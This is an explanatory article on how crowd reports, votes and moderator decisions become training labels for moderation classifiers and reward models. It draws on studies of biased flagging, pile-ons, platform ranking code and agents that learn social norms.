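# Crowd disapproval as a training label for what is acceptable

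## How disapproval is turned into a training label

Crowd disapproval means negative reactions from many people, such as reports, downvotes, thumbs-down clicks or low ratings. Social media platforms and the companies behind AI chatbots collect these reactions and train software on them, so that it can judge new material before anyone complains. The method is cheap and can handle far more material than any staff of moderators could. But people react badly to things for different reasons, and their reactions rarely show why. An opinion that most readers dislike can draw more complaints than a threat that only its targets understand, so software trained on those complaints may learn to remove the opinion and leave the threat up.

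Scholars first noticed the ambiguity in reports, or flags, which users send to tell a platform that some content breaks its rules. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) opens with a case from Facebook. Several people flagged a still of two men kissing, from the British soap EastEnders, as graphic sexual content, and Facebook took it down. Critics pointed out that pictures of straight couples kissing drew no such attention, and Facebook restored the image and apologised. Crawford and Gillespie argued that a flag looks like a single data point but can reflect a mix of motives. At minimum, it means "I object". The platform stores only a flag, a date and a category, and uses that record in place of the person and their objection. In their account, algorithms helped to sort the flags, while human reviewers made most of the decisions. Companies now also train models on these records.

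### From a reaction to a model

Kindness Reminder, which Nextdoor (2019) launched on its social network for neighbourhoods, is a small example of the whole process. It applies machine learning to comments that neighbours had flagged in the past. When someone writes a reply that looks potentially hurtful, the software asks the writer to reconsider before anyone else has read or reported it.

People react to content, and the company counts the reactions or takes a sample of them. It then applies an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's judgements into one label or score. The rule can be a crude threshold, such as removing anything with 150 reports, or a majority vote. It can also be a conversation, as on Nextdoor, where local volunteers "review and come to a consensus on reported content" (*Announcing Our New Feature to Promote Kindness in Neighborhoods*, 2019). Some rules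 give certain people more say. In 2014 YouTube let a chosen list of "super flaggers" flag up to 20 videos at a time, and the European Union's Digital Services Act has since created "trusted flaggers", expert bodies whose work *There is literally zero funding* (2026) examines. Community Notes, the crowd-written context on X, gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree.

Whichever rule the company uses, it produces a label, which is the answer the model learns to predict for a training example. A model that sorts content into categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable, is called a classifier. After training the classifier, the company uses it on content that nobody has judged.

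Nextdoor did not specify in its announcement whether the model learnt from every flagged comment or only from those that volunteers went on to remove. The difference matters because removal means that a few neighbours looked at the comment and agreed with the person who flagged it. Nextdoor's *Terms of Service Report*, later filed with California, describes machine-learning models and simpler rules that search for possible violations, with volunteers still reviewing most types of offending content.

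Many classifiers learn from raters, or annotators, instead of ordinary users. Raters are paid workers or volunteers who judge content or AI answers. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which a developer pays several raters to label each example, takes the majority answer as "ground truth" and trains a model to reproduce it. Chatbot companies add a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on human judgements to score each answer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly.

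Ranking systems can use disapproval without a moderator deciding whether it is justified. The "For You" feed on X relies on a model that predicts, for each viewer and each post, the probability of fifteen actions, from liking the post to blocking its author or reporting it. The formula that X (2026) published multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Reports, blocks and mutes have negative weights, "pushing down content the user would likely dislike". A report therefore counts as a form of dislike, and a predicted report lowers a post's score even before anyone has reported it. But each viewer gets a separate score, so one group's distaste need not bury a post for everybody, and a separate filter deals with spam, violence and gore.

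Some newer systems need no training labels for the task because a general-purpose model can apply a written policy directly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares that approach with moderation from examples. To score the models, the researchers still needed a correct answer for every post, so they aggregated their own judgments. Two of them judged each post separately, and a third settled disagreements.

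### Harm, rule-breaking and dislike

A person who reports a post may mean that it harms someone, that it breaks a rule, or only that they dislike it. Harm is damage to someone's safety, rights or ability to take part. Rule-breaking depends on what the platform has chosen to forbid. A coded insult can hurt its target without breaking any rule a moderator could point to, and a harmless off-topic comment can still break one.

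Platforms' own categories blur these meanings. Bluesky, a social network, has one moderation label for pornography and another for "rude" posts, where harm shades into dislike. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports a median labelling delay of 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for rudeness, and attributes the gap to heavier human oversight of the subtler labels. The paper's own review of 1,000 random posts found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as Bluesky had labelled. That ratio is probably based on few harmful posts, since *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* judged only 2.7% of its random Bluesky posts unsafe.

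Giving users a longer menu of reasons has limited value. Crawford and Gillespie compared the video service Vine, where users could only report or not report, with YouTube, which offered categories, subcategories and a text box. Even YouTube's menus had no option for content that is troubling but worth keeping. People also choose whichever category gets results. Starting in 2007, a group of bloggers who objected to pro-Muslim videos on YouTube ran "Operation Smackdown", which gave step-by-step instructions for flagging the videos under "promotes terrorism" and later used a Twitter feed to name each day's target.

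Other reports have little to do with the content. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) cites players who flagged teammates they blamed for losing a game, and fans of Chinese celebrities who organised mass reports against critics. In a pile-on, many people react against one person or post in a short time, whether or not they coordinate. The resulting total in a database can be the same as the total from hundreds of separate judgements.

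### Which minority

"Minority" can have three meanings in this subject. It can mean people who hold a rare opinion, whatever group they belong to. It can also mean members of a small social group, who may hold common opinions but recognise slurs and threats that others miss. Finally, it can mean the raters who were outvoted on a particular item, who may be the only ones who understood the comment or may have misread it.

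Holders of a rare opinion need a moderation system to protect them from other people's reports, while members of a small group need their own reports to count even when there are few of them. *Classification and Its Consequences for Online Harassment* (Blackwell, Dimond and colleagues, 2017), a study of a support platform for targets of harassment, criticised companies for designing reporting tools around "a seemingly homogenous user base". Raters who lose a vote have no claim to win it next time, but it is useful to know why they disagreed with the majority.

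These needs can conflict, most obviously when the rare opinion is about the small group. People on both sides can use the same report button. In 2013 Twitter added a way to report individual tweets after the campaigner Caroline Criado-Perez received many rape threats. Crawford and Gillespie note that a few weeks later white supremacists were using it to shut down feminists' accounts.

A legitimate minority view is one that few people hold and whose expression harms nobody in the sense given above, however many people dislike it. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a forum post whose author disclaims expertise, argues that popularity should not decide which views are acceptable. It says that majorities have a poor record of judging what is right, and that AI models should leave people free to develop ideas "even in spite of overwhelming unpopularity". A reader replied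 that humans agree on a good deal, for instance that their own extinction would be bad. That is true, but moderators seldom have to rule on such questions.

A definition of harm narrows the dispute over where the boundary lies but doesn't settle it, and much of the dispute concerns the "ability to take part". Someone who argues that a religion is false does not, on most readings, harm its believers. If fifty people make the argument under everything a believer posts, the believer may well leave, and reasonable people will disagree about whether that was harm or just unpleasant. Some users flag religious videos as hate speech, while religious groups flag political content as blasphemy. Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that, on average, more than a third of raters disagree with any verdict of "toxic", even after a correction for careless labelling, and they don't expect worldwide agreement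 on what counts as harassment any time soon.

### A simple model of report counts

Dislike can outweigh harm even when the people who see harm are far readier to report it. A short formula makes the reason visible:

expected reports = viewers × (share who see harm × their reporting rate + share who only dislike it × their reporting rate)

Suppose a platform removes any post that collects 150 reports, and consider two posts. All the numbers are invented.

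| | Harmless unpopular post | Coded threat |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who see harm | 0% | 6% |
| Their reporting rate | – | 20% |
| Share who only dislike it | 90% | 0% |
| Their reporting rate | 2% | – |
| Expected reports | 180 | 120 |
| Result | Removed | Stays up |

The people who recognise the threat are ten times as likely to report it as the people who dislike the opinion are to report the harmless post. But fifteen times as many people dislike the opinion, so the harmless post draws more reports. With equal audiences, this happens whenever the ratio of head counts is larger than the ratio of reporting rates.

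No threshold removes the threat and keeps the opinion, because the opinion drew more reports. At 100 reports the platform removes both posts, and at 200 it keeps both. If viewers decide independently, chance shifts the two counts by about 13 and 11 reports in either direction, so the threat would draw more reports than the opinion roughly once in 4,000 tries. With a larger audience, this would happen even less often.

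On real platforms, according to Zhang and colleagues, moderators or bots normally review flagged content before the platform acts. The number of flags may therefore only determine what they review first. Review reduces one of the errors, because a moderator can clear the harmless post. It helps less with the threat, which may be low in the queue and which the moderator may also fail to recognise.

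The formula also has no term for pranks or campaigns, and it treats all viewers who don't report a video alike. Crawford and Gillespie called these non-flaggers a "nearly illegible" population. They may approve of the video, not care, not know that the button exists, or be offended and still believe that the video should stay up. The reporting rates used here are guesses, and real ones may depend on who the target is, as the title of *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) suggests.

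### Why training makes the error worse

If a platform wrongly removes one post, the author can appeal and a moderator can restore it. But if the platform trains a classifier on its past decisions, it labels an unpopular opinion it removed as unacceptable and a coded threat it left up as acceptable, along with thousands of similar errors. The classifier learns the words and phrases that best predict removal, and these may well include the ordinary vocabulary of the unpopular opinion.

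Once the classifier is trained, the size of a post's audience no longer matters. A post that expressed the same opinion to 50 people would have drawn about one report (50 × 90% × 2% = 0.9), far below a threshold of 150, so it would have stayed up. The classifier can remove it before anyone sees it. The classifier also rates new threats in the same code as likely to be acceptable, because the training set contains examples of that code marked acceptable.

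More data of the same kind will not fix this, because the errors in the example all lean the same way. A large training set averages out many of the random mistakes that users or raters make, but it does not average out a shared bias. Gordon and colleagues identify two ways a classifier comes to reproduce the opinion of the largest group. A majority vote can discard the dissenting answers before training begins. Even if the developer keeps every individual answer, the model reduces its total error most by predicting what the largest group would say.

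The label "unacceptable" also omits the 180 reports, the 9,000 people who disliked the post, and the fact that the post hurt nobody. An engineer who later inspects the trained model will find numerical parameters but no list of opinions to suppress.

When X, then called Twitter, released its code in 2023, outsiders could see that predicted negative feedback had a high weight, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained. X released newer code in January 2026 and new weights in August, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), and it still adds the predictions into one score. The weights show how much a predicted report counts, but not why the model expects one from a particular viewer on a particular post, which depends on its training. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute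 Leibniz-HBI, similarly says of bias in the feed that preferences once visible in the source code are now inside the model.

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of the code, about 615,000 lines, from the finished timeline back to its sources. At 13 points they could trace no further because the running system depends on models, services, label lists or settings that X had not released. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since published a miniature pre-trained model that anyone can run. It is useful for seeing how the parts fit together, but much less useful for tracing a particular mistake in the live feed.

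Using a model also changes the evidence that might reveal its mistakes. In early tests of Kindness Reminder, Nextdoor found that one in five people who saw the prompt edited their comment, and that the prompt appeared less often over time in the test areas. Neighbours may have become kinder, or they may have learnt which subjects set off the prompt and stopped raising them, but the comments that would help to distinguish these explanations were never posted.

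## What user reports measure

Researchers outside the platforms rarely see real report logs, so most of what they know about reporting comes from surveys and experiments. In those experiments, people are good at telling open abuse from ordinary criticism. They are more willing to flag abuse of their own side than the same abuse of their opponents, and the gap is much larger for comments that are merely critical.

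### Abuse and criticism in a mock feed

The most complete test is *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, by Florence Enock, Helen Margetts and Jonathan Bright, which Royal Society Open Science accepted in June 2026. In 2023 they ran five preregistered experiments with 1,581 people in the United States. Each participant read part of a news story and then scrolled through made-up comments below it, each with a flag icon. The researchers told participants to flag anything they found offensive and would normally report.

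Of the 48 test comments, 24 were abusive and 24 mildly critical. Enock and colleagues adapted the abuse from real posts, including calls to hang one party's supporters and comparisons with vermin. A typical critical comment complained that a party's members "focus on the wrong issues". Comments about the two sides differed only in the target's name, so wording could not explain differences in flagging. The five experiments covered party politics, vaccination, climate change and abortion rights, with about half the participants on each side of the dispute. Abortion was the topic twice, with misogynistic abuse of women in both camps. In the last experiment, participants saw comments about both sides in one feed, whereas in the other four they saw comments about only one side.

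Participants flagged the following shares of the comments:

| Dispute | Abuse of own side | Abuse of other side | Criticism of own side | Criticism of other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party politics | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion, one side in the feed | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion, both sides in the feed | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

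Across both sides, readers flagged between 47% and 60% of the abusive comments and between 1.3% and 3.5% of the critical ones, so they were 17 to 36 times as likely to flag abuse as criticism. This suggests that they were not using the report button merely to express dislike.

On a real platform, though, criticism is much more common than abuse. If a feed held twenty mildly critical comments for every abusive one, then at these rates between about a third and just over half of all flags would be on the criticism. The experiment also made reporting easy. The participants were earning money, had just read a reminder about community standards, and had nothing else to do on the page. People report much less in ordinary life. Enock and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by the British regulator Ofcom that only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. Because the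 abuse in the experiment was blatant, the results also don't show how often outsiders would flag a coded threat.

Which groups showed the bias varied by topic. Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats treated the two almost alike. In the climate experiment, believers and non-believers both favoured their own side. In the vaccination experiment, supporters of vaccines favoured their own side when flagging criticism, and opponents did so when flagging abuse. When participants saw both sides under attack in the same feed, the gap between how often they flagged abuse of their own side and abuse of the other side shrank from 11.7 percentage points to 3.8. Enock and colleagues suggest that professional moderators, who see abuse aimed at all sides, may be less biased than ordinary users, but they have not tested this.

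### What the bias does to totals

Participants flagged abuse of their own side 7% to 22% more often than abuse of the other side. The paper's abstract gives this bias as 17% to 63% because it compares odds, the chance that someone flags a comment divided by the chance that they don't. When people flag about half of the comments, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of rates.

Suppose 80% of a platform's users belong to one group and 20% to another, everyone sees the same posts, and people are *r* times as likely to flag abuse of their own group. Then identical abuse draws flags in these proportions:

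abuse of the majority : abuse of the minority = (0.8*r* + 0.2) : (0.2*r* + 0.8)

The measured rates give 4% to 13% more flags when the abuse targets the majority. A difference of that size could change a post's place in a queue, but it would not hide open abuse of a minority. A reader who mistook the abstract's figures for rates might choose *r* = 1.4, which gives 1.32 against 1.08, or about 22% more flags.

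In the climate experiment, participants flagged criticism of their own side nine times as often as criticism of the other side. With the same 80/20 split of readers, 3.8% would flag a critical comment about the majority and 1.3% would flag the same comment about the minority, a ratio of nearly three. Across the five experiments, this ratio ranges from 1.4 to 2.9. People with minority views are likely to criticize the majority, so this bias affects dissent more than abuse. The calculation is rough, because a few easily offended participants could account for much of such a low flagging rate, and members of a real 20% minority may behave differently from participants in an evenly divided experiment.

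In the invented example of the unpopular post and the coded threat, 2% of people who dislike a harmless post report it, and 20% of people who see harm do. Participants flagged criticism of their own side at a rate similar to the first, 2% to 5%, and the 20% figure agrees with Ofcom's survey.

A platform could protect the unpopular post by dividing reports by viewers. The post had 180 reports and 10,000 viewers, a rate of 1.8%, which is close to the rate for ordinary criticism in the experiments and far below the rate for abuse. But the coded threat had a rate of 1.2%, so by this measure it would seem even more acceptable.

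### Who sends reports

All of this assumes that everyone is equally inclined to report. *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint et al., 2026) compared people known to have reported something with the wider public. The researchers worked with REspect!, a German organisation that accepts reports of potentially illegal content and was the country's first trusted flagger. Anyone who filed a report received an automatic reply with a link to a survey, and 699 people completed it between May 2024 and July 2025. The comparison group was 1,353 adults, sampled with quotas to approximate the German population.

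The reporters were only slightly older than the other groups, averaging 47 compared with 46 in the comparison survey and 45 in the population, though the abstract describes them as older. Of the reporters, 54% were men, 39% were women, and 7% chose another gender or preferred not to say. About 45% had at least a bachelor's degree, a higher share than in the comparison group, but that group had too few highly educated people because the polling firm could not fill its quotas.

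The two groups differed far more in their politics. Within the previous year, 84% of the reporters had signed a petition and half had attended a protest. They were concentrated at the left end of the political scale, while the comparison group clustered around the middle. The reporters' scale ran from "liberal" to "conservative" and the other from "left" to "right", so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is too wide to be due to the labels alone. When asked to choose between free speech and protection from harm, the reporters leaned towards protection and the public towards free speech.

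Users who report content and have strong political views aren't necessarily reporting views they dislike. More of them had reported content aimed at groups they did not belong to (39%) than attacks on themselves (18%). Many had also experienced abuse directly, and about half said that someone had threatened them online with physical harm. When Quint et al. asked why they reported things in general, 35% cited civic duty and 19% cited advancing a particular cause. A small number of frequent reporters, whose politics were more uniform than those of the rest, sent a disproportionate share of the reports, so a raw count gives their judgement the most weight.

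These respondents don't represent everyone who reports content. About 34% of Germans say they have reported content to a platform, but only around 5% have gone to an outside organisation, according to an earlier survey that Quint et al. cite. Going to REspect! takes more effort than reporting to a platform, and many of its users went there because they had given up on the platforms. In an average month, only 5% to 11% of those who received the survey link completed the questionnaire, and they may have been the most committed users.

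An American experiment with a better sample also found political differences. In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Feezell, Conroy and colleagues (2023) showed 2,500 members of a representative panel four short feeds, each with one inflammatory post that stayed within the usual platform rules. One post called all police officers racist, and another wished members of the left-wing Antifa movement dead. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report all four. The posts attacked targets on both sides, so this looks more like a general readiness to report than a defence of one's own side, although the researchers had not planned the comparison.

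The researchers had planned to test whether the poster's identity matters. They varied the name and photograph so that the same words seemed to come from a Black or white man or woman, or from an unidentified poster. They expected participants to report women and Black people more often, and to be more lenient toward posters who shared their own race or gender. They found neither effect, though the experiment cannot exclude small ones, and a stock photograph in a survey is a weak cue compared with a profile someone has followed for years. Still, the null result makes it harder to blame lopsided reporting on prejudice against the poster. Enock and colleagues did find a bias when they varied the target of a comment instead of the poster.

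### Disagreement as a reason to remove

People may also act against a comment because they disagree with the opinion it expresses. Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues tested this in *Censoring Political Opposition Online* by asking people to help moderate what they believed was a real forum. Two weeks earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey, the same people had answered questions about abortion, including how much they felt "one with" their side's position. Psychologists call a strong feeling of this kind identity fusion.

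In the larger of two studies on abortion, 540 participants judged 28 comments. They chose to delete 32.4% of the comments that opposed their position and 20.6% of those that agreed with it. Among strongly fused participants (one standard deviation above the average), the figures were 36.4% and 18.7%. Weakly fused participants showed a smaller gap, 29.5% against 21.3%. An earlier study of 223 people found a gap of nearly 14 percentage points among strongly fused participants and none among weakly fused ones.

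Participants deleted 47% of the offensive comments and only 6% of the inoffensive ones. For each standard deviation of fusion, the gap in deletion rates between opposing and agreeing comments grew by about four percentage points when the comments were offensive and two when they were not. So any one participant was unlikely to delete a polite opponent's comment, though strongly committed participants were more likely to do so. Participants were also somewhat more willing to ban someone who posted opposing comments than someone who posted agreeing ones (21.3% against 15.4%), but Ashokkumar and colleagues did not find that fusion made a significant difference there.

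Political opponents still agree on a good deal. In the experiment behind *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Republicans and Democrats both prioritized removing hate speech against Black and Jewish people over removing hate speech against white people. People who agree on which hate speech is worst can still disagree about what counts as hate speech, but the result suggests that party affects reports of the gravest abuse less than it affects reports of ordinary political argument.

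In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, Shen, Yoder and colleagues analysed 350,376 posts from Big Issues Debate, a group on the knitting site Ravelry. Most members were liberal, and conservatives complained of unfair treatment. Members flagged posts, and moderators then struck out whatever they judged to break the rules. The researchers classed members as holding unpopular views if their posts received more "disagree" than "agree" marks from other members in most of the threads they joined. They also estimated how risky each post was from its style of speech, such as curt exclamations or dismissive questions.

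At the same level of risky speech, the odds that moderators would act against a post were 5.7 times as high if its author held unpopular views. Shen and colleagues call the bias small because the effect was only 0.13 on a standardised scale, and they argue that members exaggerated it. The two numbers are compatible because moderators rarely acted against any post, and they left most posts by conservatives alone. But a several-fold increase in a rare penalty may still matter to someone who posts every day, and it may well explain why the complaints persisted.

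The bias may have come from the members who flagged posts rather than from the moderators. Liberals greatly outnumbered conservatives, so a rude conservative post had many more readers with a motive to flag it than an equally rude liberal one. Moderators who judged every flagged post fairly would still have penalised conservatives more. The complaints fit this account, since most members corrected by moderators accepted that they had broken a rule but objected that others had got away with the same thing. Only the moderators and the two members involved could see a flag, so Shen and colleagues could not separate biased flagging from biased judging. Their measure of risky speech is also approximate, and some of the "disagree" marks may have been reactions to tone.

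### Pile-ons and the defences against them

Several reports are better evidence than one only if the people who sent them decided separately. In the climate experiment, participants flagged 52.5% of the abuse and 2.5% of the criticism, so a flag from a randomly chosen reader multiplies the odds that a comment is abuse rather than criticism by 21. If there is one abusive comment for every twenty critical ones, one flag makes the odds of abuse about even, and a flag from a second randomly chosen reader raises them to about 22 to 1. But if the second person flagged the comment only because the first one asked, the odds are still about even, even though the database contains two flags in both cases.

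An organiser therefore needs few followers. If 200 people receive a link to a post and 90% report it, the post gets 180 reports, as many as the unpopular post in the earlier example got from 10,000 people acting independently. Some organisers work openly, as Operation Smackdown did on Twitter and the celebrity fans mentioned by Zhang and colleagues did on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

Reporting channels can also become targets. After the announcement that REspect! had become a trusted flagger, attackers targeted its portal and the link to the survey by Quint et al. The researchers removed 156 fake responses, which would otherwise have made up nearly a fifth of the data. They had time to apply exclusion rules to a single questionnaire, whereas a platform has to separate fake reports from genuine ones for every disputed post while the dispute is going on.

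Such campaigns don't prove that most reports are dishonest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site where human inspectors checked users' reports. Users who sent more reports also had more reports upheld, and the researchers concluded that people were generally not abusing the system. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would be just as high if inspectors had rejected half of each user's reports. Still, nothing in the data suggests that most reports were false.

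A platform can limit the effect of a pile-on by counting related reports as one, for instance when they arrive within minutes of each other from accounts that followed the same link. This reduces the influence of a fan club, but also that of a small community whose members warn each other about a threat and sensibly report it together. The two patterns can look identical in the log, and losing reports harms the small community more.

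Another defence is to give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports moderators upheld. New accounts then have little influence, and someone who reports every opponent soon loses theirs. But this treats agreement with moderators as reliability, so it undervalues people who recognise harm that moderators miss. Scoring people by agreement generally has this problem. People who have never reported anything, including many first-time targets of abuse, have no record.

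*Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) proposes charging a fee for each report, which would make a campaign of thousands of reports expensive. Victims of abuse would also have to pay, and would pay more the worse the abuse, although the platform could pass the money on to victims who report. The paper also proposes letting other users check reports to reduce moderators' work, but this would return the decision to a crowd that may share the reporters' bias.

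In a survey for *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents mentioned the abuse of flagging and wanted platforms to verify that a flag comes from a human and has no political agenda behind it. Software can look for automated accounts, but it can't determine a user's motive from a click. The participants in the experiments on bias may also have been sincere.

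That leaves human review, which can clear a harmless post but is slower and costs more. On Yahoo Answers, inspectors usually settled a report within a day. Reviewers can't consider a post that nobody flagged, so review may not have helped the conservatives on Ravelry. Their judgement also isn't a neutral measure of harm. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) asked 798 members of a Reddit debating forum how they would handle comments that someone had reported. Four of the forum's five rules each had the support of more than 70% of members. But the correlation between members' opinions of particular comments and what moderators had done was only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

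Members matched the moderators' decisions only slightly more often when Koshy and colleagues asked them to predict those decisions instead of giving their own. Reported comments are more contentious than most, so members and moderators probably agree more often across the whole forum. But contentious comments are the ones that reach moderators, and a company that trains a classifier on upheld reports trains it on the moderators' reading of a rule, which the community may not share.

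### Meta's move to reports in 2025

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave user reports a larger role. Its software had been searching for violations of any policy. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, announced that the software would now focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would act on less severe ones only after someone reported them. Meta would also raise the level of confidence its filters required before removing content. Zuckerberg said the filters had been removing too much legitimate content, and acknowledged that after the change "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Meta ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States at the same time.

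Most of the public argument was about the fact-checkers, but Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who had worked on online harassment, told Fortune (2025) that he was more worried about the move to reports, because it covered self-harm, bullying and harassment. Often only a few onlookers understand these matters. If three people recognise the harm and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, as in Ofcom's survey, there is a 51% chance that nobody does. With ten people, the chance falls to 11%. The change has the opposite effect on people with unpopular opinions, because software no longer looks for minor offences in their posts but hostile readers still can.

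Published figures don't show what share of user reports leads to action. According to Enock and colleagues, Meta counted 3.4 million pieces of hateful content that it acted on in the first quarter of 2025, but there is no matching count of reports. Quint et al. also note that platforms do not systematically disclose data on reporting. One of their survey respondents wrote that "nothing happens on Instagram and Facebook when you report something".

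Platforms use reports to improve their software as well as to find individual posts. When a company stops searching for lesser violations, its reviewers see mainly what users report, so most of the decisions it can use to train the next classifier come from those reports.

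## Votes, removals and sanctions as norms

User reports record only objections, while votes also record approval. Posts that readers and moderators leave alone are a looser sign of approval. Researchers have used all of these to train software on a community's norms, meaning the patterns in what the group rewards and punishes. The software can often predict how a community will react, but an accurate prediction doesn't show that a norm prevents harm. Vote totals are also a poor guide to what members think.

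### Agents that punish as the group does

The plainest case involves no people at all. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, put software agents into simple video games where each agent could zap others nearby. One zap freezes the target for a while, and a second soon afterwards costs it points. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, called their design the Classifier Norm Model. It has four parts:

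1. Whenever one agent has another within range, the system logs what the first agent saw and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent learns from the whole log.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on the log to predict, from a single image, whether the group would disapprove.
3. An agent earns a bonus if it zaps when its classifier predicts disapproval, and pays a penalty twice as large if it zaps when the classifier predicts approval. Holding fire earns nothing either way.
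4. Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error to score points in the game, which includes avoiding other agents' zaps.

The log does not record why one agent zapped another. Agents also zapped rivals to reach food first, and the classifier treated those zaps as disapproval too. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the earliest norm was something as simple as zapping any agent that might compete for a visible berry.

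In one game, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by settling on one. Half the agents get double points for red berries and the other half for green, while nobody gets extra for blue. Planting takes time away from eating, so each agent is better off leaving it to others. In the other game, agents must clean up one of two kinds of pollution before apples will grow, and if they clean both equally they get no apples.

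Groups that used the model settled on one colour or one kind of pollution more often than groups of ordinary learning agents, and they scored more points. They punished each other with zaps about as often in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from how they used the zaps.

Vinitsky and colleagues describe a "bandwagon" effect. At first the agents behave almost randomly, but by chance they zap some behaviour slightly more than the rest. The classifiers learn this pattern, the bonus encourages agents to repeat it, and it grows. Some groups ended up planting blue, although red would have suited half of the agents better and the others equally well. An agent that plants red in a blue field slows the harvest a little, so punishing it helps the group in the short term but keeps the group from switching to red. The researchers accept that the norms can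 be arbitrary, as many human norms are, and add that in some games the method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair ones.

### Rules that do no good in themselves

Pointless rules may still have indirect benefits. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), groups of eight agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry and cut the value of later berries from four points to one. With such a long delay, agents in groups without rules never learned to avoid the poisonous berry.

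In a second set of groups, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared in a different colour to the others, who could then earn points by zapping it. Those agents did learn to avoid the poison. A third set had the same rule plus a "silly" one, which marked agents for eating a certain harmless berry. They avoided the poison even better, apparently because the extra offences gave them more practice at punishing. But their total score was higher only in the middle of training, because punishment also lowers the group's score.

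This is a reason not to dismiss every pointless norm as waste, but it is a weak argument for enforcing one on a platform. The experimenters chose the forbidden berries, so every group with rules had the right rule about poison from the start. The agents also had identical tastes and the silly rule burdened them equally, whereas a pointless rule about speech mainly burdens the people who want to say what it forbids.

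People can also turn a dislike into a prohibition. In one study in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants read that an imaginary people, the Glerks, don't like eating purple berries because they find them icky. As the information passed down a chain of participants, later participants were more likely to judge that eating the berries was forbidden and deserved punishment. They also rated eating them as less safe, although the original text mentioned only distaste.

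### Reddit verdicts and votes as training data

Language models can learn norms from much richer records, especially Reddit, a site with thousands of forums called subreddits. On one of them, r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Readers answer with abbreviations such as YTA (the author is to blame) or NTA (someone else is). Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, collected about 627,000 of these verdicts on 32,766 stories and trained models to predict them.

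Each story's label was based on the verdicts in direct replies and ignored upvotes, so a verdict that thousands of readers had endorsed had the same weight as one that nobody noticed. The samples are small, with a median of eight verdicts per story. In one story, the author closed the door on a salesman before the salesman could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven verdicts blamed the salesman. Agreement among seven people who chose to answer on that forum is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

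Many stories divided the readers, and Lourie and colleagues wanted their models to predict both the majority verdict and how divided the readers would be. A 50% probability from an ordinary classifier may mean that readers will split evenly, or that they will agree but the model can't predict which way. The researchers changed the last layer of their models to separate the two cases. In most of their comparisons, models trained on all the verdicts predicted the spread of opinion better than models trained only on the majority verdict.

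*Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)*, a dataset by Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, uses upvotes as training data. It contains 385,000 pairs of replies from 18 subreddits. Both replies in a pair answer the same question, and the dataset labels the one with the higher score as the one people preferred. The pairs are meant to show which reply is more helpful, and developers can use them to train reward models. Because earlier replies have more time to collect votes, the dataset includes a pair only if the higher-scoring reply was posted later. Its successor, *SHP-2*, has 4.8 million pairs from Reddit and the question-and-answer network StackExchange.

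### Closeness to accepted posts

Most communities have no such set of ready-made comparisons. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose learning from whatever a community has accepted, in the sense that the posts stayed up and members engaged with them. Their method first converts every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. It then scores a new reply by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

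log p(x | h, c) ∝ log [ (1/k) × Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) ]

Here *x* is the embedding of the new reply, *h* the conversation it answers, and *c* the community. The method finds the *k* past conversations most similar to *h* and takes their replies, *xⱼ*. *K* measures closeness, from about 1 for nearly identical texts to about 0 for very different ones. A reply therefore scores highly if it closely resembles what people have posted in similar conversations. The method labels the higher-scoring of two candidates "preferred", and a language model trains on such pairs as if people had chosen between them.

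Gerard and Volkova tested the score on pairs from the Stanford data, with *k* set to 150. They measured how often it picked the reply voters had preferred, which guessing would do 50% of the time, and compared the result with that of a reward model trained on votes.

| Subreddit | Density score | Model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |
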